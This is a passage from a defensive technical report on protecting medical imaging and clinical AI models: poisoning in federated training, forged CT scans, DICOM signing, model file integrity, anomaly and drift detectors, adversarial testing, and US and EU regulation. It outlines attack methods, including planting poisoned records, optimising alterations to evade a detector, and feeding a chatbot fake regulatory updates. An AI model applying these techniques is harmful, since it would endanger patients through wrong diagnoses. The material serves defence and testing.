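The usual defence, called robust aggregation, limits how much one participant can affect the result. Suppose nine hospitals each send a change of about 0.1 to a parameter, and a tenth, dishonest hospital sends a change of 5. The average is 0.59, but the median is still about 0.1. The dishonest hospital can respond by sending changes within the normal range that push slightly in the same direction every round. Using the median can also mean ignoring changes from an honest hospital whose patients differ from the others', such as a children's hospital.

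Abtahi and colleagues name robust aggregation as the main defence for federated learning but call it inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They also say that poisoning with 250 samples succeeds at least 60% of the time in this setting. The support for that figure is weak, because they cite a paper by Wan and colleagues on ordinary instruction tuning rather than federated learning.

Privacy measures can also interfere with the defence. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the hospitals' changes, so the server can't calculate their median. The participants must either use a protocol that checks each encrypted change before adding it or let someone see the individual changes.

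Privacy law causes a similar difficulty when a poisoning pattern is visible only across several hospitals. In one scenario, Abtahi and colleagues imagine 200 to 500 people who visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, which AI scribes enter into their records. If 250 visits were spread over 50 clinics, each clinic would have only five. The records would have genuine provenance because the visits would be real. The researchers estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but they know of no precedent and rate their confidence in the scenario as low.

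The US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict the comparisons across clinics that could reveal such a pattern, and many institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. But both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations or legitimate security purposes. Abtahi and colleagues therefore call these obstacles "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", a milder position than the newspaper article's.

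Hospitals can plan for secure auditing before they start training a model together. For example, each could count its pneumonia patients under 20 and how many of them the model missed. Three misses among five patients at one hospital prove little, but 150 among 250 across 50 hospitals would be strong evidence of a fault if the model normally misses 10%. Secure aggregation suits this task because the auditor needs only the totals. If the totals look suspicious, a contract can let a named investigator examine the records at each hospital without copying them elsewhere.

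Such an audit finds only patterns that someone has thought to count, and a dishonest hospital can report false numbers, so the investigator also needs the right to check a sample of the underlying records. The EU could build such rules early into the European Health Data Space, which is to connect health data across its 27 member states. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures that put it into operation, and Abtahi and colleagues want these measures to include robust aggregation, adversarial testing and security certification for vendors.

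## Checking inputs, model files and updates in use

A model trained on clean data can still give a wrong answer if someone alters a patient's scan before it reaches the model, or changes the model's file on the hospital's server. Hashes and signatures reveal such changes by comparing the data with an earlier, trusted version. Statistical tests flag unusual data, so they need no earlier version. Signatures on scans appear to be rare in hospitals, and even an accurate statistical test raises far more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare.

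### Altered CT scans

Neither doctors nor software can reliably recognise a well-made forged scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a generative network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them. The network redraws a small block of the scan to fit the tissue around it. Three radiologists read a mix of 70 altered and 30 genuine scans, at first without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour to be healthy. A lung cancer screening model got every altered scan wrong.

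After the researchers warned the radiologists about the attack, it still succeeded with 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones according to the paper's introduction, or 70% and 90% according to its detailed results. By both sets of figures, the warning helped more against added tumours than against removed ones.

The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, in which software pasted stored images of real tumours into healthy scans. One radiologist spotted all ten fakes but also marked three of the ten genuine scans as fake, and took about two hours to review the 20 scans.

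Mirsky and colleagues also showed that an attacker could reach the scans. In a covert penetration test at a working hospital, they attached a small device to a CT scanner's network connection, then intercepted and altered scans in transit.

### One CT scan from scanner to report

When a patient has a chest CT, the scanner reconstructs the images and sends them to the hospital's picture archive (PACS). The model fetches the scan from the archive and returns a finding, and a radiologist writes the report. The files and most of the network messages follow DICOM, the international standard for medical images. The table shows what someone could alter at each step.

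| Step | Possible change | Check that can show it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and scanning | The patient's identity or the order for the scan | Match name, birth date and order number with the hospital's records | A false identity that someone entered in every system |
| Scanner to archive | Pixels or patient details in transit | Encrypted transfer; a signature from the scanner | Encryption misses changes before sending or after arrival |
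| Storage in the archive | The stored scan | The scanner's signature, or a hash recorded at acquisition | A removed signature, if the archive also accepts unsigned scans |
| Archive to model | Missing images, or another patient's scan | The same signature or hash; format, range and device checks | Faint changes, if there is no signature or hash |
| Model | Parameters, settings or software | Signature check at loading; reference scans with known answers | Later changes in memory that don't affect the reference scans |
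| Report | The finding or its wording | The radiologist's signature | A finding that was already wrong when the radiologist signed it |

TLS encryption would have stopped the device at the scanner, provided each machine checked the other's certificate, but the hospital hadn't switched encryption on. Its PACS supplier, which has more than 2,000 installations, told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals don't encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

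More recent figures exist only for badly protected servers, so they leave out well-run hospitals. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, counted 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone on the internet could reach in November and December 2025. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic, although some others may encrypt on a different port. Almost all (99.56%) accepted connections addressed to a default name, which suggests that they don't check names. The researchers work for a company that sells protection for such systems.

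### Signing a scan

TLS protects a scan only while it travels between two machines, whereas a digital signature stays with the scan. DICOM (2025), a proposal to revise the signature rules, describes how software hashes and signs a chosen list of fields. The software stores the signature in the file's header, along with the list and a certificate that identifies the signer.

A signature protects only the fields it covers. If it covers the pixels but not the patient number, someone can assign a genuine scan to the wrong patient without invalidating the signature. If it covers every field, routine changes also invalidate it. For example, a hospital that imports a scan may have to replace the patient number, order number and study description to fit its own system (DeJarnette Research, 2013). It is therefore better to sign the pixels separately from the details that hospitals routinely change.

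DICOM provides for signatures by different signers:

- The scanner can sign each image it creates. According to DICOM (2024), this signature can verify that the pixels haven't changed since the image's creation, but manufacturers don't have to include it.
- The technician or doctor who approves an image can sign it too. Under DICOM (2026), this signature covers the pixels and any details that the signer could see and verify.
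- An archive can sign what it passes on. DICOM tells it to check incoming signatures wherever possible, remove any that permitted reformatting may have broken, and add its own over the fields it could verify.
- Software can also sign structured reports, for which DICOM has separate rules.

When an archive replaces the scanner's signature with its own, everyone who later uses the scan has to trust the archive. An intruder who controls the archive could alter a scan and then sign it. To guard against this, the scanner can also send a hash of each image's pixels to a log that the archive's administrators can't change. The 32-byte hashes for a 500-image CT take up 16 kilobytes, so a log for 100,000 such scans takes up 1.6 gigabytes. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends cryptographic or logged links from each diagnostic image to its scanner, its patient record and all later processing.

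A valid signature doesn't show that the data were correct when the scanner signed them. The wrong patient may have been in the scanner, or malware on it may have altered the image before signing. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes a signing chip for cameras and microphones, placed directly after the part that turns the sensor's signal into numbers. A CT scanner would need more than that, because its computer calculates the images the doctor sees from the sensor's measurements, and a signature on the measurements wouldn't cover those images.

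### How many hospitals use signatures

DICOM has allowed signatures since 2001, but apparently no one has published a count of the hospitals that use them. Mirsky and colleagues considered a signature from the scanner the best way to detect their attack, but had not seen signatures in use in any PACS. A year later, Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, wrote that most scanners didn't support signatures. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures while most of their other devices couldn't use them, and manufacturers saw little demand.

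The other obstacle is managing keys. Every scanner, archive and viewer needs a certificate, a private key and a list of certificates to trust, and certificates expire. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* listed the lack of infrastructure for managing keys as an obstacle in 2007. Eichelberg and colleagues still found no accepted standard for renewing certificates automatically in a PACS network. Signing software, however, is available. DCMTK, an open-source toolkit that ran on 44% of the exposed servers Huq and Alves found, includes the scanner's signature profile.

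A hospital can start by putting a small computer between an older scanner and the archive to sign each image as it passes, a solution that Eichelberg and colleagues cite. The archive then has to reject unsigned images from that scanner. Otherwise an attacker can alter an image, delete its signature and pass it off as an ordinary unsigned scan. Signatures also lose their value after a few years as certificates expire and computers get faster, so long-term archives need a periodically renewed timestamp from a trusted third party.

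The hospital should also specify the hash algorithm, because the 2026 edition of DICOM still permits MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash under both. Someone who can prepare two such files before signing could get one signed and later substitute the other, although this weakness doesn't let an intruder alter an existing scan and keep its hash. DICOM also permits SHA-256, which has no known weakness of this kind.

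Watermarks are harder to remove than signatures because they are hidden in the pixels. But they alter the image, and Eichelberg and colleagues warn that a network trained on both marked and unmarked scans could learn to recognise the mark instead of the disease. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes a newer watermark that shows which part of an image someone has changed and can restore the original. It located the altered areas in a set of magnetic resonance images with an F1 score of 0.715, below the 0.750 of a rival method, because the images are smooth and have little fine detail to hide the mark in. A hospital would still need a signature to prove that nothing in an image has changed.

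### Format, range and identity checks

Simple checks before a scan reaches the model can find errors and crude tampering. The software can confirm that a chest CT contains the expected number of images, evenly spaced and without duplicates. It can also check the density values, which are about −1,000 for air and 0 for water. Values near 0 where the lungs should be suggest a serious illness, a conversion error or the wrong body part. These checks can't detect a convincing fake tumour, because its values match those of a real one.

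The software should also clear the first 128 bytes of a DICOM file, which the standard leaves free for other uses. Eichelberg and colleagues describe how someone can use this space to make a file that is both a valid scan and a working Windows program. Hospital virus scanners often skip medical images.

Device matching compares a scan with the scanner's records. If the header names scanner 3 at 14:10 but that scanner's log shows no patient between 14:00 and 14:30, someone may have substituted the scan or changed its details. The same comparison can reveal a clinic that submits one patient's scan under another's name. An insurer without access to the clinic's logs can't make this comparison, so it may have to require a signature from the scanner.

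### Signing the model and its settings

The vendor can sign the model file, and the hospital's server can check the signature whenever it loads the file. The server should get the vendor's public key separately from the download, since an intruder who replaces the file could otherwise replace the key too. It should also check the same copy that it loads, because someone could swap the file on disk if the server checks it and then reads it again.

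A model's answer depends on more than its parameters. The invented readmission score gave one patient a risk of 35% and flagged everyone above 30%. Raising the threshold to 60% in a settings file would remove that patient's flag without changing any parameter. Swapping "benign" and "malignant" in a list of class names would do more damage. The vendor should therefore sign a list of hashes for all the files that affect the answer, including the code that prepares the images.

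Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that the computer runs as it loads the file. A malicious file can therefore take over the server before the model reads any scans. Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only numbers and their descriptions, but someone could still alter the numbers, so the file also needs a signature. A signature alone doesn't make a pickle file safe, because the vendor may unknowingly sign one that already contains malicious instructions.

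A bill of materials lists a product's software, public base network and other components, with their versions. A hospital can use it to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. Huq and Alves describe a flaw in DCMTK up to version 3.6.3 that lets an attacker run programs on the server. A hospital may not know that its imaging model uses DCMTK to read scans unless the vendor has listed it.

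These checks don't show that the model's output is correct. Baydili and colleagues point out that performance can fall when a model moves to new institutions or patient groups, so a model with an intact file and a valid signature can still give bad advice there.

### Updates and rollback

An update can introduce an attacker's changes or a mistake, so the hospital needs to check more than the update's signature. It can first install the update on a separate server and run a fixed set of reference scans. If the results differ from the vendor's by more than rounding error, the file, the settings or the installation is wrong.

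The new version can then run beside the old one for a few weeks without showing its answers to doctors. Suppose the two versions process 2,000 scans and give different answers on 60. A radiologist can review those 60 to see which version is right more often. This comparison won't find errors that both versions make.

The hospital should keep the previous version and its settings in case an update fails. But an attacker can use this option to restore an old version with a known weakness, because its signature is still valid. The server should therefore record the oldest version it may load and refuse anything older unless two authorised people approve it.

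A hospital using a cloud service can ask for the version number with every answer. If the answers for its reference scans change but the version number doesn't, the hospital should ask the vendor why.

### Changes in memory

A signature check at loading doesn't detect later changes to the parameters in memory, such as those Eclypsium's engineers made. To detect them, the server has to check the parameters again while the model is in use.

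The server can check whether a loaded model has been altered by hashing the parameters in memory and comparing the result with a hash taken just after loading. At 500 megabytes per second, hashing a 100-megabyte model takes 0.2 seconds. The server has to hash the copy used for the calculations, which is often in the graphics processor's own memory. If it checks once an hour and the model processes 12 scans an hour, up to 12 scans could go through an altered model before the next check. Someone who controls the operating system could also make the check return the old hash, which is one reason to use the hardware protections described earlier.

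Reference scans test the whole model, so they can detect a change whatever its cause. They work well against large faults. For example, a single bit flip can turn a parameter of 0.005 into about 1.7 × 10³⁶, which would probably make the model's answers useless for every scan. A careful attacker would make small changes that affect only certain patients, and the reference scans might not include anyone like them.

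### Documents that a model retrieves

Some language models look up guidelines, drug information or patient records before they answer. An attacker can change the answer by changing one of these documents, without altering the model. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping approved documents in a separate collection, signing each one on approval and checking the signature at every retrieval. The attack in which researchers gave Doctronic's chatbot fake regulatory updates might have failed if the chatbot had accepted such updates only from a signed collection.

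The search index also needs protection because it determines which documents the model finds. Someone who alters it can keep the model from finding the current dosing guideline, even if every document is intact. A guideline's signature stays valid after the guideline is replaced, so the system also has to check for a newer version. If the answer shows the title, date and relevant passage of its source, the doctor can notice when the source is wrong or outdated.

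Patient records are harder to protect because many people add to them every day. A signature can show which account a referral letter came from, but not whether the letter is true or contains a hidden instruction to the model.

### Detectors for unusual and manipulated inputs

If a scan has no signature, the operator can only judge whether it looks normal. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input lies from the data the model knows. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the list of numbers f(x) that a network computes for the scan x:

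D(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) )

Here μ is the average of these numbers for normal scans, and Σ describes how much each one varies and how they vary together. Suppose there are only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A scan that is 2 above the average on both is one standard deviation away on the first number and four on the second, so its distance is √(1 + 16), or about 4.1.

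To set an alarm threshold, the operator can convert the distance into a conformal p-value. With n normal reference scans, it is

p = (1 + number of reference scans with a distance at least as large) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 reference scans are at least as unusual as the new one, p is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. An alarm that goes off when p is 0.01 or lower will flag about 1% of normal scans, as long as new scans resemble the reference scans.

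The p-value measures how unusual a scan is but not whether it is genuine. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI-generated chest X-rays submitted to an image collection as real. It proposes two automatic checks, one for technical quality and one for signs of artificial origin, followed by a search for a record of the image's creation. An X-ray that passes both checks but has no such record remains unverified.

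Distances for whole scans are also poorly suited to finding a forged tumour, because the tumour can fill very little of the scan. In the crude forgeries by Mirsky and colleagues, the tumours came in blocks of 32 by 32 by 32 points, each about 0.02% of a CT scan, which can have more than 157 million points. Other detectors look for breaks in the noise that every camera sensor leaves in its pictures. One of them didn't work on the altered CT scans without adaptation, because reconstructing the images changes the noise.

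Detectors for adversarial examples often test how stable the model's answer is. The software runs the model on the original scan and on a slightly blurred copy, then compares the probabilities. If the model gives 90% for "healthy" on the original and 35% on the copy, the 55-point difference suggests the first answer depended on faint details. Blurring can also remove a small, real sign of disease, so a large difference doesn't prove an attack.

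An attacker who knows of the detector can try to fool both it and the model. Instead of looking only for the change δ that produces the desired diagnosis t, the attacker looks for one that minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + λ · D(x + δ)

In this formula, f is the model being attacked, L measures how far its answer is from t, D is the detector's alarm score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. An attack that also avoids the alarm may require a larger change to the scan or fail more often, so the detector still has some value. An attacker without the detector's parameters can build a surrogate for it, as they can for the model. As with other defences, a vendor's test should include attackers who know the detector. The operator should send alarms to its own security staff, not to the account that submitted the scan, since an attacker could use the responses to find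 the alarm threshold.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift monitoring means checking for changes over weeks or months instead of judging each scan. In their 2021 review of radiology models, Kulkarni and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change: in the inputs, such as an older population; in how common a disease is; and in what a finding means, for example after a new diagnostic guideline.

A simple monitor counts how often the model reports disease. If it normally flags 5% of 2,000 scans a week, the operator expects about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of about 10. A week with more than 130 would be very unusual by chance. The cause might be an attack, but a flu outbreak or a new scanner is more likely. An attacker who alters five scans a week would keep the count well below 130. One who alters a few more every month could also escape notice if the operator keeps updating the normal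 rate from recent weeks. The operator should therefore keep an older baseline as well.

The count doesn't show whether the answers are right. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend continually comparing the model's answers with human labels on a sample of cases. If the model is usually right on 90% of cases, a monthly sample of 200 gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The operator would probably notice a fall to 80% within a month, but might need several months to be sure of a fall to 87%.

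They also suggest retraining the model on the most recent data when its performance drops. The operator should first find out why it dropped, because after an attack those data may contain the manipulated scans.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one study in 100,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of manipulated studies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of genuine ones (its specificity). In 100,000 studies, the expected numbers are:

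| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 manipulated study | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 99,999 genuine studies | 1,000 | 98,999 |

Only about one in 1,050 alarms is real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 genuine studies.

Nobody knows how common manipulated scans are. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the imaging informatics society SIIM, told Healthcare in Europe that there are no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. If only one study in a million is manipulated, about one of the detector's alarms in 10,500 is real. An insurer might use the same detector on claims from clinics it already suspects. If one scan in 200 is manipulated there, 100,000 scans produce 475 real alarms and 995 false ones, so nearly a third of the alarms are real.

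### Responding to an alarm

A hospital with 100,000 studies a year would get about 1,000 false alarms, or nearly three a day. It can't treat each one as an attack, and blocking the flagged scans would delay care for patients whose scans are almost all genuine. But if staff come to assume that every alarm is false, they will also ignore a real one.

The first response should therefore be automatic. The software compares the scan's pixels with the hash from the scanner. If they match, nobody has altered the scan since the scanner recorded the hash. The alarm may still be useful, because the model may be unreliable on an unusual scan and the radiologist should know that. If this comparison clears 99% of the false alarms, about ten false alarms a year remain. About one in 12 of the remaining alarms is then real, and there are few enough for a person to investigate them properly.

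If the pixels don't match or there is no hash, staff can retrieve the original from the scanner, which usually stores recent scans. A radiologist reads the original, and the hospital disregards the model's answer until someone explains the difference. In an emergency, doctors should treat the patient using the available evidence while the check continues. If the original is gone and the finding would lead to surgery or chemotherapy, they can confirm it with a new scan or a biopsy. Repeating the CT after every alarm would expose about 1,000 patients a year to unnecessary radiation.

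Staff should keep the suspicious file, its header and the access logs, since reprocessing the scan could destroy the evidence. They should also count alarms by scanner, sender and user account. A hospital that gets 1,000 alarms a year should expect about 19 a week, so 40 in one week would strongly suggest that something has changed, especially if most came from one source. An intruder who alters a single scan won't affect that count, and staff may catch the change only by comparing the scan with the scanner's original.

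## Testing the protection and documenting it for regulators

A manufacturer or hospital has to attack its own system to find out how well its protection works. If hiding the parameters is supposed to hinder an attack, testers should run that attack twice, once with the parameters and once with only an ordinary user's access. The difference between the results shows how much hiding the parameters helps, and the result with the parameters shows how much protection would remain if they leaked.

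### Preparing the tests

Testers first need a list of the harms that matter, such as a missed tumour or the exposure of a patient's diagnosis. Mitra and colleagues (2025), who develop tools for assessing machine-learning devices before they go on sale, start from public data on recalls, adverse events and known vulnerabilities. A hospital can add its own near misses.

The testers then record the hashes of the model, its settings and its code, because a result applies only to the version they attacked. They should also write down the pass criteria before they see any results. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends doing this and hiding the test data from the developers in studies of a device's performance. Both precautions also make sense for tests that attack the model.

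Neither the FDA's draft nor the EU's AI Act sets numerical limits for such attacks, so manufacturers have to choose and justify their own. The criteria below are examples.

| Test | What to measure | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scans | Share of diseased scans that the model wrongly calls healthy after alteration, with and without the parameters | With the parameters, fewer than 5% of altered scans get past both the model and the automatic checks |
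| Copying | Accuracy of the best copy after a year's normal volume of queries | The copy stays at least 5 percentage points less accurate than the original |
| Membership | Each patient's exposure θ, reported by group | No patient above 0.8 when the attacker has only the answers |
| Planted records | Share of planted records caught before training and traced to the right account | At least 90% caught, and all of those traced |
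| Altered files | Number of altered files that the software refuses to load | All refused, with the reason in the log |

### Altered scans

Testers could start with 200 scans that show disease and that the model reads correctly. They make two altered copies of each scan, one with access to the model's parameters and one without, and try to get the model to call each copy healthy. The same limit on pixel changes applies to both copies. Without the parameters, the testers use the best surrogate model they can build and as many queries as a real account allows. If they hide the disease in 160 scans with the parameters and 60 without them, hiding the parameters lowers the attack's success rate from 80% to 30%.

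An attacker who has the parameters can also use attacks that don't need them. When testing with the parameters, evaluators should therefore count a scan as successfully attacked if either kind of attack works on it. Otherwise, a weak gradient attack could make leaking the parameters look harmless.

Testers are most likely to get a misleading pass if they use only weak attacks. They can check an attack by removing the limit on how much it can change the pixels. Its success rate should then approach 100%, because it could replace the whole scan with a healthy patient's. If the rate stalls at 40%, the attack is faulty, perhaps because a defence hides the gradient. The testers should also give the attack more steps until its success rate stops rising, and try it on an undefended model. Averaging over all kinds of error is also misleading, because secrecy may protect well against attacks that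 hide disease but poorly against those that fake it.

Published attacks that use a model's parameters often succeed on most images, so many current models would fail a strict criterion if tested alone. The criterion in the table therefore covers the model together with the automatic checks around it. If 160 of 200 altered scans fool the model but the comparison with the scanner's hash stops 155 of them, five of the 200, or 2.5%, get through. The same model would fail if patients uploaded photographs from home, because those have no scanner hash. The manufacturer has to repeat the test for every route by which images reach the model.

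### Copying

The number of queries should match what a real customer could send. A clinic that submits 200 studies on each of 250 working days sends 50,000 queries a year, so a test that stops at 1,000 would be misleading. The testers can train copies of the model after 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 answers, using several network designs and the public network that the vendor started from.

They should also train a network on whatever public labels exist, without the model's answers. Suppose the original is right on 90% of test scans, the best copy on 84% and this network on 80%. The model's answers improved the copy by 4 percentage points, and hiding the parameters still preserves a 6-point lead. A copier who had the parameters would reach 90% immediately.

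A vendor can also pass this test by giving the testers poor images or by blocking their account as unfamiliar, but a real copier may be an established customer who sends ordinary queries. Copying harms the vendor's business more directly than it harms patients, so a vendor may decide to accept failing this test. It should then assume that attackers have a good copy, and use the copy that agrees most with the original model as a surrogate in the altered-scan test.

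### Membership in small groups

For the membership test, the developer calculates θ for every patient as described earlier, using 200 versions of the model. The testers do this once with the answers the interface returns and once with the parameters. They report the highest values by diagnosis, age, sex, ethnic group and hospital, because an average over all patients could give a misleading pass.

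With 100 versions of the model trained on a patient's data and 100 trained without it, an unexposed patient's θ would rarely exceed 0.7 by chance, even among 100,000 patients. A value above 0.8 therefore very probably reflects a real leak.

Testing a single trained model gives too little evidence about a small group. If an attack identifies none of 40 patients with a rare cancer, the true rate could still be about 7%. Repeating the attack on 200 versions of the model measures the exposure of those 40 people much more precisely. Training 200 versions of a large model may cost too much, in which case the developer has to report a rougher estimate.

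### Planted records

The testers work on a separate copy of the data pipeline and submit altered records through an ordinary account, without warning the reviewers. They could change the labels of 50 X-rays from "pneumonia" to "no finding", all for patients under 20, and add a small mark to the corner of 50 others. They count how many altered records the pipeline catches, then train a model on the records that pass and measure how it performs on patients under 20 and on scans with the mark.

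If the pipeline catches 45 of 50 records, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. At a 90% catch rate, an attacker who plants 250 records still gets about 25 into the training set.

Planting gibberish or holiday photographs would make the screening look more effective than it is. So would using testers who don't know the screening rules, because an insider would probably know them. Hiding the parameters does little to protect the data pipeline, so one run of the test is enough. Afterwards, the team should compare the real dataset's hashes with those from before the test to check that no planted record has entered it.

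### Altered files

The testers try to load a model file with one changed parameter, a settings file with a different threshold, a reordered list of class names, a file signed with the wrong key, and a genuine but outdated version. The software should refuse all five and show no result rather than repeat an earlier one. It also has to load the current, genuine files, since software that refuses everything would pass the rest of the test.

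Changing one parameter in a model file tests the signature check, because the file is still readable and only the check can stop it from loading. Cutting the file in half is a misleading test, because the software would probably fail to read it even without the check.

### What US regulators ask

The FDA's draft names seven AI risks that attackers could cause or worsen:

- data poisoning
- model inversion or stealing, in which someone infers details from a model or replicates it
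- evasion (adversarial examples)
- leakage of training data or of the data that the model processes in use
- overfitting, which leaves the model unable to cope with modified patient data
- bias
- performance drift, for example because someone slowly shifts the inputs

Under the draft, manufacturers should at least do penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and fuzz testing, in which they feed the software malformed inputs. Manufacturers should also explain why their tests suit the model's risks. Fuzz testing alone doesn't show whether a slightly altered scan would mislead the model, because such a scan isn't malformed. The five tests above would help a manufacturer justify its testing.

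The draft suggests hashes and anomaly detection against poisoning, and adversarial training and strict input checks against evasion. Manufacturers that use adversarial training or differential privacy should explain how they manage the possible loss of accuracy. The draft has no separate list of controls for model stealing, and the closest are access controls, data encryption and watermarks that prove ownership.

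The document is still a draft, and "should" in FDA guidance means recommended but not required. The FDA put finalising it on its B-list, the second tier of its priorities, for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. Manufacturers already have reason to prepare. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, describes a dramatic increase in the agency's questions about AI security, even for products that don't connect to the internet.

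The FDA issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) on 3 February, replacing a version from June 2025. The guidance covers medical devices in general and is final but also nonbinding. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revision as minor policy changes or technical clarifications. The AI draft lists the security objectives in the guidance's 2023 edition, which include authenticity, confidentiality and timely updates.

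Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding and applies to "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers have to provide a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale. They also need processes that keep the device reasonably secure, including patches. The security firm Blue Goat Cyber warns that missing information can put an application on hold.

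In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative models, such as those that write X-ray reports. The paper sets no requirements, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out, but it raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model underlying a product as well as the manufacturer's own model.

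### What the EU asks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The measures must suit the risks and circumstances. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy.

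*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidental and hostile changes. But the Act lists attacks under cybersecurity, so the results of the altered-scan test belong under cybersecurity in a manufacturer's documents.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for high-risk AI in medical devices back a year to 2 August 2028, as a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL shows. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, is 2 December 2027.

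The requirements apply to systems already on the market on the relevant date only if their design changes substantially afterwards. The law firm Cobalt notes that the regulation doesn't define "substantial". Retraining a leaked model from scratch might count as a substantial change, so a vendor should get advice before it needs to retrain.

The AI Act applies alongside the EU's medical device rules. This may change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

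### Threat modelling under AAMI CR515

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515:2025), which covers threats at stages from data collection to maintenance. It supplements SW96, AAMI's standard for managing security risks. The law firm Hogan Lovells counts 15 types of threat in CR515, including poisoning, evasion, model inversion, membership inference, manipulated outputs and compromised software libraries.

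A threat model records who could attack each part of a system, what access they would need, how the attack could harm patients and which control applies. For example, a contractor with write access to the server could raise the alert threshold of the readmission score, leaving high-risk patients without follow-up care. The control is the signature on the settings file, and the altered-file test provides evidence that it works.

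The FDA added CR515 to its recognised standards, effective 19 February 2026. The trade magazine 24x7 suggests that hospitals can also use the standard to evaluate vendors' claims. A hospital could ask a vendor which of the 15 threats it tested, and request the results for attackers with and without access to the model's parameters.

### Whether any of these texts requires secrecy

| Text | Legal force | What it asks that bears on the parameters | Must they be secret? |
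|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's AI draft | Recommendations, not final | Address model inversion and stealing | No |
| FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance | Recommendations, final | Address confidentiality as a security objective | No |
| Section 524B | US law | Manage vulnerabilities and provide patches | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU law, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Counter confidentiality attacks where appropriate | No, but secrecy may be one suitable measure |
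| CR515 | Voluntary guidance | Consider model inversion and membership inference | No |

A manufacturer could therefore publish its model's parameters if it dealt with the resulting risks. A manufacturer that hides them still has to show how it handles poisoning, altered inputs and the other threats.

Some transparency rules also make it harder to keep details about a model secret. The FDA's draft recommends that public summaries name the class of model and describe the size and source of its datasets, without disclosing trade secrets. The parameters can stay private, but these details help someone build a surrogate.

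### Responding to a suspected theft or tampering

If someone may have altered the model or its inputs, the hospital should immediately stop using the model's answers and switch to its normal procedure for working without them. It can disconnect the server from the network, but before restarting it, staff should copy the memory, model file, settings and logs to storage that any suspect account can't change. A restart reloads the parameters from disk, which would erase a change made only in memory and the evidence of it.

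Before restoring the model, the hospital has to close the route the intruder used. It then installs a verified version and runs the reference scans. If it suspects poisoned training data, it needs a version trained before the suspect records were added.

The hospital also has to find the patients whose results may be wrong. If the last successful check was at 08:00 on Monday and staff stopped the model at 14:00 on Wednesday, 54 hours of results are in doubt. At 12 scans an hour, that is 648 scans to run again on the verified version. A radiologist can start with the scans whose results change.

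If someone steals the model but does not tamper with it, the hospital can use the earlier tests to decide whether to keep using it. In the example above, a leak raises the attack's success against the model from 30% to 80%, but the scanner's hash still stops nearly all altered scans, so the hospital could reasonably keep using the model. A service that accepts photographs from home has no such check and may need to suspend decisions that someone could profit from manipulating.

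The hospital should tell its clinicians and the vendor about the incident, and the vendor should warn other customers who use the same version. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and separate rules cover reports of corrections and removals. In the EU, an organisation generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Patients need to know if a false answer may have affected their care or if the leak could reveal something about their health.

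If the training data were poisoned, the developer must retrain the model. This means removing the suspect records, training again on a verified version of the dataset and repeating the tests.

### Why nobody can recall a leaked model

A vendor can't recall a stolen parameter file the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty infusion pump. The manufacturer knows which hospitals bought the pump and can collect or repair each one, but the vendor doesn't know who has copies of the file. Every copy works as well as the original, even on a computer that never contacts the vendor. Revoking a certificate may stop the vendor's own software from loading the file, but a thief can use other software. A court can order people to delete the file only if they have been identified.

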